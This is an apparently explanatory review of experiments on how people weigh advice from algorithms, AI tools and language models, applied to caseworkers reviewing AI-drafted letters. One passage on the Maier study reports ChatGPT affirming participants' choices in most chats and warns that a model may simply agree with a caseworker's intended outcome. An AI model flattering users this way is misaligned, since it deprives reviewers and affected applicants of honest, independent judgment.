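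Experiments on machine aids give less clear results. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI tool, a set of image classifiers of that period, gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw its output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise their diagnoses.

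| | AI alone | AI shown at the start | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | – | 71% | 65% |
| Clearer findings, AI right ($p$) | – | 96% | 94% |
| Clearer findings, AI wrong ($q$) | – | 62% | 66% |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so the correct answer is more dependable. On these, the radiologists who diagnosed first caught slightly more of the AI's errors but also wrongly overrode slightly more of its correct answers. These figures are far from exact, because the groups were small and the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. If they were exact, diagnosing first would give better results only when the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time.

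The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. This fits an explanation of discounting described in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, that people anchor on their own first estimate. Asking for a judgment first may replace anchoring on the AI's advice with anchoring on that judgment.

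These radiologists revised so little that their final answers are a fair stand-in for unaided diagnosis, so they can be used to estimate how much a flag influenced the other group. They marked 25% of findings as present when the AI's confidence was just below the threshold for a flag and 40% when it was just above. Most of that 15-point rise must come from the X-rays themselves. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start went from 20% to 48%, so roughly 13 points of their rise probably came from the flag. Flags had less influence on findings that needed immediate care, where the two groups accepted them at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%), though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results.

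Both groups caught more than 60% of the AI's errors on the clearer findings, so neither was rubber-stamping, but both were still less accurate overall than the AI. This accuracy gap may overstate their mistakes, because the researchers chose images on which experts had tended to disagree and took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the truth.

Radiologists who diagnosed first were also less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when the AI disagreed with them. An office that introduces this order to make reviewers more independent might find that they also stop treating disagreement with the AI as a reason to look again.

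Earlier experiments with lay participants also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that when people made their own prediction first, Green and Chen found marginal gains in accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato's group detected no difference. Together with the radiologists' results, these findings suggest that order has little effect on final accuracy, at least for aids that give a score or a yes-or-no answer.

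### From numbers to letters

An office that wants independent judgment from its reviewers can ask them to decide each case before they open the draft. The reviewers also need to keep that decision out of the request for the draft. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, showed that people who mention their own view when they ask for advice gain less from combining the two opinions, because the opinions then share errors. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What’s Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who think a question through first are more likely to mention their view, because it comes to mind more easily. This research concerns advice in general, but a caseworker who has decided on refusal and asks a language model for a refusal letter is in a similar position, since the letter will support the refusal and the caseworker will learn nothing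 from it about whether refusing was right.

None of these experiments gave one group a finished letter and another a blank page, and it is not obvious how their results would apply to drafted letters. Unlike an age or a distance, a letter contains a decision, the facts behind it, the reasons and a tone, and a reviewer can resist the draft on one of these while accepting it on the others. The draft can also lead the reviewer to overlook things. If it leaves out the applicant's medical evidence, the reviewer has no suggested number to disagree with and has to notice that the evidence is missing.

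Judging a case before seeing the draft therefore protects only the points that the first judgment covers. A caseworker who has written down "refuse" can compare that with the draft's decision, but has nothing to compare with the date, the income figure or the appeal deadline in its third paragraph. An office could ask for those in advance as well. The radiologists who diagnosed first took no longer than the others, but they recorded their diagnoses by ticking boxes. A caseworker who had to note the facts and reasons for every case before opening the draft would already have done much of the work that the draft was supposed to save.

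## People abandon algorithms after seeing them err: the Wharton forecasting studies

In the experiments so far, people took or resisted advice one question at a time. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, studied whether people choose to rely on an algorithm at all. They argued in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, and will abandon the algorithm even when they have seen it do better. If that happens in offices too, reviewers who have seen a drafting tool fail will probably stop signing whatever it produces.

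### Betting on the algorithm or on a person

In three of the five studies, participants played an MBA admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real student, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. In the other two studies they ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The researchers built a statistical model for each task from the same kinds of information.

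Four of the studies had the same structure. One group watched the algorithm make 10 or 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another group made the forecasts themselves and also learned the true answers. Others saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the algorithm's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. They had to choose one or the other before seeing the cases. In the first study, the choice covered ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth.

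In Study 2, all participants were in the group that saw both, and the payment rule varied. In Study 4, participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, so nobody could choose their own.

| Study | Participants | Forecast | Algorithm's average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
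| 2 | 206 | MBA students | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

The algorithm was far from perfect, but it beat people in every study, and in the airline task it made about half as much error as they did.

The original paper shows the choices only in a chart. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the Study 3b data, gives the counts. The table shows the shares calculated from those counts and participants' reported confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

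| What participants had seen | Chose the algorithm | Confidence in the algorithm | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The algorithm's forecasts | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of participants who had not seen the algorithm at work bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had seen it make errors. The difference of about 14 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but it is moderate. Even among participants who had never seen the algorithm err, 43% rejected it.

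The shift was probably larger in the MBA studies. Kluver's blog review, *Algorithm Aversion*, summarises the paper's chart as a fall from 60–70% to 20–40%. That overstates the fall in Study 3b, but the test statistics suggest a stronger effect in Study 1.

Choosing their own forecasts over the algorithm's cost people money. In Study 3b, the algorithm's forecasts would have earned an average of $0.49 and the participants' own $0.30. In Study 1, the figures were $1.78 and $1.38. The algorithm did better in practice for 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts. Even those people chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

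### Confidence after seeing errors

In all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less confident in it than people who had not. Confidence in the human forecaster fell reliably only in Study 4. Participants did not see the algorithm and the human make identical mistakes, but the human errors were larger on average, which makes the difference in reaction more striking.

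Study 4, in which the human forecaster was a stranger, suggests that some of this is leniency towards oneself. Confidence in the stranger fell from 3.11 to 2.79 among people who had seen only the stranger's forecasts, and confidence in the algorithm fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among those who had seen only the algorithm's. People therefore lost more confidence in the algorithm than in the stranger, but the difference was smaller than when they compared the algorithm with themselves.

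High expectations also contributed. People in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts expected the algorithm to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. The algorithm's shortfall was a good reason to think less of it, but not to rely instead on someone who did worse.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a further explanation, that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one matters much more to them than the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. Suppose a participant's disappointment is the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always 16 points off causes a disappointment of 4. A human forecaster who is exactly right half of the time and 36 points off otherwise causes a disappointment of 0 or 6, which averages 3. The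 participant would choose the human, even though the human's average error is 18 points and the algorithm's is 16.

The earlier data fit this only partly. Participants in every group of Study 3b thought the algorithm was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among those who held that belief, seeing the algorithm err still reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%. But if Dietvorst and Bharti are right about uncertain fields, reviewers will be most willing to abandon a tool that predicts something like reoffending, where even the best forecast is often wrong. They would also have little basis for deciding which of its forecasts to doubt.

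### Later tests of algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a replication of Study 3a because similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they wanted to be sure that 3a was not a fluke. The reanalysis reproduced Study 3b's published figures, which rules out a calculation error but adds no new participants.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people over successive forecasts after an otherwise good advisor had given them bad advice. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence against the Wharton finding. Other researchers report the opposite, that people give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm.

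Researchers also use the term "algorithm aversion" for behaviour that may have little to do with algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and counts any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as aversion. The rate was 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, so ordinary egocentric discounting could produce the same rates. A reviewer who failed to follow correct advice in this way would be making a wrongful override, whatever the cause.

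### People accept an imperfect algorithm they can edit

The Wharton group then tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them all that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount.

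In a second study, with 816 people, the researchers reduced how much participants could change the model's forecasts. The share choosing the model was 47% with no changes allowed, 71% with changes of up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5 and 68% with up to 2. A limit of 2 percentiles let people correct very little of the model's 17.5-percentile error, but nearly as many chose the model under that limit as under a limit of 10. On average, those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33, and those limited to 10 changed them by only 5.

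In a third study, with 818 people, those who could edit the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to use them unchanged, and people limited to changes of 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could edit without limit. When participants chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been allowed to edit chose to use the model without editing, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged.

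Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the main test on a new task. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. People were again significantly more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts. Charts showing how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect.

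Letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary study by the Wharton group, allowing adjustments of up to 5 percentiles raised the share of participants who used an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Part of the apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be a general reluctance to be bound by someone else's answer. That reluctance cannot explain all of it, because participants in Study 4 of the 2015 paper were choosing between two outside sources and still turned away from the algorithm after seeing its errors.

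A caseworker reviewing a draft letter can normally reword it, change a date or rewrite the reasons, and most people in these experiments accepted a flawed model when they could edit its forecasts. If being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles was enough to make people comfortable with a flawed model, changing a greeting and softening a sentence might be enough to make a caseworker comfortable with a flawed letter. This is a conjecture, since no one in this line of research tested letters, but it counts against treating algorithm aversion as reassurance that reviewers won't rubber-stamp drafts. The finding is strongest when people must accept or reject the machine's answer whole, which draft reviewers seldom have to do.

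### What the edits did to accuracy

Letting people edit the model's forecasts improved accuracy overall because more people used the model. But the third study tested the effect of the edits themselves by randomly assigning people to a method in its first round, and people who could edit freely made significantly larger errors than people who had to use the model unchanged. When edits were limited to 10 percentiles, errors were about the same as with no editing.

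When people chose their own method in the second round, the average errors were:

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Participants selected themselves into these groups, so this comparison is less reliable than the first-round comparison, but it shows the same pattern. Free editing did more harm than limited editing because it let people move further from the model's forecasts.

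People who edited the model's forecast freely were still heavily influenced by it. In the first study, their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's answer. The Wharton researchers attribute this to anchoring, which helped here by keeping people from making very large errors. If the Göttingen experiments on worthless advice are a guide, anchoring would pull people just as strongly towards a bad draft.

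Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful about edits. In their experiment, 67 of the 68 people who beat the model had seen its predictions, which the researchers take as a sign that seeing them helped people find and correct the model's shortcomings. Luck could also explain the result. Someone who starts from the model's forecast and adjusts it slightly will fairly often end up a little ahead of the model by chance, whereas someone who forecasts alone has to make up the whole difference in skill.

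### From one bad draft to the next

Algorithm aversion protects against rubber-stamping only if a reviewer learns that a draft was wrong, remembers it, and responds by checking later drafts instead of rejecting them all.

Participants in the 2015 studies learned the actual outcome after every practice forecast. A real admissions officer would have waited years, because the measure of success included promotions and pay rises two years after graduation. Many caseworkers would never find out whether they had erred, because an applicant wrongly refused may give up, or appeal to a tribunal that the caseworker never hears from, and someone wrongly granted a benefit has little reason to complain.

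The reviewer in the first example approved 900 of 1,000 drafts and missed 135 errors. If the reviewer later learned of one in 20 of those errors, that would be about seven, and the other 893 approvals would look like successes.

Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors. Their theory therefore predicts little aversion in an office where people don't find out about the mistakes they signed off on. In an experiment discussed below, benefits caseworkers could not tell how good a chatbot was, which suggests that doing the work is not enough to show someone how good a tool is.

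A reviewer can also learn that a draft is wrong by comparing it with the file. But then the comparison has already caught the error, and aversion can only make the reviewer warier of the next draft. The critics worry about reviewers who sign without comparing, who are the least likely to see an error and so the least likely to become averse.

More feedback does not necessarily increase aversion. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* links aversion to overconfidence and argues that repeated decisions with clear feedback and money at stake could reduce aversion, because people would learn how good their own judgment is. If an office showed its reviewers every error, including their own, they might trust the tool more, which would be the right response if the tool was better than they were.

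Researchers have barely tested how long the effect of seeing an algorithm err lasts. Participants in the 2015 laboratory studies made their choice within the same 20-minute task in which they had seen the errors, not a month and 300 other cases later. The little evidence on persistence comes from the third editing study, in which people learned after ten forecasts how far off they had been. More than 80% of every group then chose to keep using the model in some form, and all of them had the option of editing it in the second round.

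In an earlier draft of that paper, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that, after feedback, people who could edit the model's forecasts lost less satisfaction and confidence than people forced to use the model unchanged. They left this out of the final version because participants had also just read about two other methods, which might have changed their ratings. If the result is sound, the freedom to edit would weaken the reaction to errors that is supposed to keep reviewers alert.

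The 2015 studies cannot show whether people respond to errors by checking, because checking was not an option. The closest test is a condition in which people could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts and had to decide which ones. In an airline version of this experiment, 77% of people in this group chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could not change its forecasts. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some of those who used the model moved far away from it on the forecasts they overruled, and did not make good use of the chance to correct its worst ones.

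Even the sceptics who did well in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues were partly indiscriminate, since they rejected more of the correct figures as well as more of the wrong ones.

### Dropping a tool and catching its errors

A reviewer who gives up on a tool decides every case alone, with accuracy $b$. In the earlier example, the reviewer alone is right in 70% of cases and the machine gets 850 of 1,000 drafts right. After dropping the machine, this reviewer makes 300 errors, where rubber-stamping would have left 150. The reviewer gets 105 of the machine's 150 wrong cases right, which looks like a catch rate of 70%, but gets 255 cases wrong that the machine had right.

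The reviewer in this example does not know which 150 drafts were wrong and would have treated all 1,000 the same way. Dropping the tool reduces errors only when the reviewer is better than the machine ($b > a$). In all five of the 2015 studies, people were worse than the algorithm, so participants who abandoned it lost accuracy.

Aversion could still help protect people against a very bad tool. An office whose software was right 50% of the time would want its staff to stop using it. The 2015 studies cannot show how well people would do this, because the algorithm was the better forecaster in each of them, so abandoning it was always the wrong choice. To learn whether people can tell when to abandon an algorithm, researchers would have to give some participants one that forecast worse than they did, and see whether they abandoned it sooner than the others.

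Catching particular errors usually takes knowledge the machine lacks. Participants in the Wharton experiments had no such knowledge, since the models used the same facts they saw, but professional forecasters sometimes have it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts adjusted an algorithm's forecasts. Large adjustments reduced error, but the many small ones did not help. A caseworker is in the position of the experts who made large adjustments if they have spoken to the applicant or have a medical letter that never reached the system. If they have only the documents the machine also used, they are closer to the students in the Wharton experiments.

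## People sometimes prefer algorithms: the algorithm appreciation studies and advice from language models

Participants in the Wharton experiments lost confidence in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who had seen no mistakes gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to identical advice labelled as a person's. If the word "algorithm" alone makes advice more persuasive, reviewers may be more willing to approve a machine's draft than a colleague's.

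### The same number under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that 163 was the average guess of earlier participants, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged 415 people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

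Logg and colleagues repeated the comparison with positions in a music chart and with guesses about how much a stranger would like a potential date.

| Task | Participants | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight of the same man, new sample | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

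In the last of these experiments, another 52 people could choose to hear from either an algorithm or another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm.

The researchers described the romantic attraction experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for research on judgment, and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, the academics expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to advice labelled as human, but participants gave about 0.12 more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm.

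The gap between the two labels is about as large as the one Bailey and colleagues found between advisors described as good and those described as poor. Perhaps people take the word "algorithm" to mean that the advice is good. If so, an office that tells its reviewers how accurate the software is would add to the effect of calling it an algorithm.

People still underused the algorithm's advice. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one earlier participant and the algorithm's came from the guesses of 314. The best weight was about 0.5 for the single person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's, but participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34. Logg and colleagues also report 0.26 and 0.66, which are easy to mistake for weights but are the shortfalls from the best weights. Participants therefore fell much further short with the algorithm's advice, even though they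 preferred it.

### Professionals who discounted everything

The last experiment compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability of three events:

- that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016,
- that a North American country, the EU or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage that year,
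- that the UK would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017.

The public again gave more weight to advice with the algorithm label. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, less than the roughly 30% usual in this kind of experiment. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public's were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

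That conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 and is always 0.5 for an answer of 50%. The advised probability was 20% for Tesla, which fell just short (a score of 0.08). It was 54% for the UK's departure notice, which came (0.42), and 12% for the sanctions, which came on 29 December 2016 (1.55). Anyone who ignored the advice about sanctions and answered 50% would have done far better than someone who adopted it.

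The experiment happened to include one piece of bad advice, on the sanctions question, but the published accuracy figures average over all three forecasts and don't show how the professionals dealt with it. The professionals consistently gave advice little weight, which suggests that they resisted advice in general. That resistance would have protected them on the sanctions question and hurt them on the Tesla question.

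These professionals resemble reviewers more than online volunteers do, and they were not deferential. Their behavior counts against treating algorithm appreciation as proof that officials will sign whatever software gives them. The two groups also differed in age and sex, so expertise may not fully explain the difference in their behavior.

### How aversion and appreciation can both be real

Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the apparent conflict between the experiments. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. In the Wharton studies too, people chose the algorithm at least as often as the human until they saw it err.

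Aversion to an algorithm may not last even after it makes a bad mistake. In the flood-forecasting experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, the advisor's first forecast was so bad that following it cost a participant 30% of their starting money. The next nine were good. People told that the advisor was an algorithm gave its forecasts an average weight of 0.40, compared with 0.31 among people told that identical forecasts came from a human expert. The algorithm lost no more weight than the expert after the bad forecast, and between the second and tenth rounds its weight rose by about 0.3 more than the expert's, though that estimate is rough because the experiment was small. Participants could also tell that the bad forecast was unusual because the screen showed the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, a kind of record that rarely comes with applicants' files.

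People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. Logg and colleagues took the airline task from one of the Wharton studies and asked 403 people which estimate should determine their bonus. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate; in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people had more confidence in themselves than in a fellow participant (2.86 and 2.53), so some apparent distrust of algorithms is attachment to one's own answer.

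The third difference is the type of task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, in *Let the Machine Decide*, suggest that this is because people think machines can be logical but lack emotion and intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where humans rely on those.

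Presentation can change how subjective a task seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* tested two Facebook advertisements for algorithmic dating advice. More people clicked on the one claiming that studies favour objective, quantifiable data for choosing whom to date. An office could unintentionally make an assessment of someone's credibility seem more objective by presenting it as a score.

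The romantic attraction result fits this account badly, since few judgments seem more personal and people still gave the algorithm's advice more weight. The format may partly explain this, because participants had to predict a stranger's rating on a scale from 1 to 100, which makes attraction look like something one can calculate.

### The average over many experiments

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), the most recent large meta-analysis, covers 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. It finds that consumers are mildly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. The first experiment by Logg and colleagues found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in favour of algorithms,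 or about 62% on the same measure.

Reactions varied widely around the average. People responded worst to robots, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business. Aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. It is therefore a weak basis for expecting reviewers to stay alert, because the effect was already small and seems to be fading.

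*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes a rule for when each reaction occurs. According to MIT Sloan, it pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and coders rated each context for how capable AI seemed and how much the task called for personal treatment. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation, and otherwise prefer the human. For example, they tend to favour AI for forecasting a product's sales.

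A third meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who must act on advice generally prefer human advice, while people who only evaluate it show no significant preference. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions.

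Reviewers fall between the two groups because they must act, but on someone else's case. The same meta-analysis finds that people prefer human advice less strongly when a decision has little personal relevance. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a similar suggestion from Castelo and colleagues, that people may be more open to algorithms when deciding for others.

### The weight people give to language models

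Most of this evidence comes from statistical models and averages. Fewer experiments have used language models, and their results depend on which human the model is compared with.

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki had 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what share of each a human had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or from another student, and could revise their own. They gave ChatGPT's estimates a weight of 0.592 and other students' estimates a weight of 0.326.

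Advice from ChatGPT and advice from other students were almost equally accurate, with an average error of about 28 percentage points each. The students' own first estimates were about as accurate. If the errors were independent, the best weight for advice from either source was near 0.5, so the students gave slightly too much weight to ChatGPT and clearly too little to each other.

In 2025 Fu and Hanaki tested 133 more students and added advice from academic linguists. The students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and earlier students' 0.322. The linguists' estimates were the least accurate of the three, off by about 31 points, though the linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate. The students could not know how accurate the linguists had been, so they apparently relied on what they expected of a linguist.

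Students in 2025 used ChatGPT far more in daily life than those in the earlier sessions, but they did not give its advice more weight. Frequent users also did not rely on it more than others. Students gave more weight to whichever source they believed was better at the task.

Other recent results are closer to a tie. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised forecasts after advice from a human expert, an "enterprise AI" or a "personal AI". On average, they gave the most weight to the human expert (0.44), followed by the personal AI (0.41) and the enterprise AI (0.38). But when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the forecasts for each source, the enterprise AI came first with 0.65, and the other two had 0.55. The fitted weight depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Neither ranking is secure, because the study had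 so few participants and the interval around the human expert's fitted weight was 0.37 to 0.71.

Researchers also disagree about the results of an older experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which gave people identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. Fu and Hanaki cite it as evidence that people are more likely to act on advice labeled as AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots how far people changed their beliefs and finds similar patterns for both labels. Both could be right if the label affects whether people change their beliefs at all but has little effect on the overall size of the change.

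### Fluent explanations and disclosed errors

ChatGPT gave the Osaka students only a number, whereas a language model in an office also gives well-expressed reasons, which might make its advice harder to resist.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence. Some of its 572 participants had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, discussed it with another participant, or made it without any discussion. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from human advisors, and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. Participants rated it as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by around 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure.

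Average donations did not differ significantly. People gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

This does not show that people can resist a fluent argument, because when advisors suggested an amount, the averages were nearly the same (£36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from people). ChatGPT also adapted to participants and mostly agreed with them, which left them little to resist. When asked directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, but in conversation it affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors. A caseworker who tells a language model which way a case should go may get the same agreement, at greater length and with better reasons than a colleague would offer.

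Good writing seems to affect how people rate advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies with 210 participants in all, in which experts ranked language models' advice on everyday well-being above the most popular replies on Reddit. Human advice could compete after subtle polishing. But Maier and colleagues found that even a large advantage in ratings may not change a decision, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. To isolate the effect of explanation, researchers would have to hold a recommendation fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

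The flood-forecasting experiment is still the closest evidence on how people react to disclosed errors, but its advisor was a simple forecasting algorithm. Someone who finds a false sentence in a fluent letter may react differently, treating it as a slip in an otherwise competent text.

### A preference is not an ability to find errors

Whether people prefer an algorithm depends on the task, what the algorithm is compared with, and what they have seen of its performance, so neither aversion nor appreciation can settle in general whether people rubber-stamp its advice. In most of these experiments, people who preferred the algorithm still stayed closer to their own first answer than to its advice. Rubber-stamping would mean adopting the advice completely, which is a weight of 1.

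Even a stable preference would leave the main question open. Take the earlier reviewer who decides 1,000 cases before seeing the drafts and is right in 70% of them. Suppose that a human label leads this reviewer to accept 30% of the drafts they disagree with, and an algorithm label 45%, whether those drafts are right or wrong. The approximate results for a good tool and a bad one are:

| Drafts that are right | Share accepted after disagreement | Missed errors | Wrongful overrides | All errors |
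|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30% | 76 | 178 | 255 |
| 85% | 45% | 92 | 140 | 232 |
| 50% | 30% | 255 | 105 | 360 |
| 50% | 45% | 308 | 82 | 390 |

The algorithm label reduces total errors when the tool is good and increases them when the tool is bad. In both cases, the reviewer misses more errors. The label does not change how well the reviewer can tell a right draft from a wrong one.

The Osaka data show a similar pattern. Students were more likely to improve with ChatGPT's advice than with another student's when the advice was accurate, and less likely when it was inaccurate. Relying more on a source increases the effect of both its accurate and its inaccurate advice.

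*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a more informative measure. When a person's first decision disagreed with the AI, it calculates how often the person accepted the advice if it was right and how often if it was wrong. A reviewer who can recognise errors will accept right advice often and wrong advice rarely. Where people saw the advice before deciding, the paper estimates both rates by comparison with a group that had no AI, a method that would also work for ordinary draft review. Logg and colleagues' experiments cannot show how often people accept wrong advice, because nearly all the advice in them was good.

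## Dutch school boards and civil servants: following scores that fit a stereotype

In most of the experiments so far, people could compare the advice only with their own judgment. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a score and a written evaluation that contradicted it, to test whether they would follow the score anyway. The second and third experiments also tested whether participants would follow the score more often when it counted against someone from a negatively stereotyped minority.

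### Choosing which teacher loses a contract

Participants took the role of a school board that had to end the contract of one of three teachers. They saw scores from 1 to 10, which the researchers said were 95% accurate, and written evaluations. Going by the scores would mean choosing a different teacher than going by the evaluations. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human experts had.

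| Study | Participants | Algorithm compared with experts | Moroccan name compared with Dutch name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No difference (11.5% and 11.9% followed the score) | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No significant difference | 12.3% and 8.6% followed the score |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Fewer followed the algorithm | The gap ran the other way |

If participants had simply rubber-stamped the score, all of them would have chosen the teacher with the lowest one, but only 12% did. Even that figure may overstate how many deferred, because someone who skipped the text and picked one of the three teachers at random would choose the lowest-scoring one a third of the time. If a third of participants had done this, they alone would have produced a rate of about 11%.

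These results are weaker evidence against the worry about rubber-stamping than they look, because of how the researchers defined automation bias and where they put the contrary evidence.

### Deferring to machines and experts alike

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as people following the algorithm more often than they followed human experts who gave the same score. They found no such bias in any of the three studies.

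This comparison isolates the effect of the word "algorithm", as the experiments by Logg and colleagues did. It does not measure how much people defer. If 60% of participants had followed the score in both groups, the test would still have found no automation bias, even though most participants would have gone against the evaluation in front of them. Under the older definition by Mosier and colleagues, each person who wrongly followed the algorithm would have made a commission error, even if they would have followed an expert too.

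The label's effect matters to an office deciding whether to replace expert reports with software. But an office that already uses the software needs to know how many wrong drafts get through, and the 12% is more informative about that than the lack of a difference.

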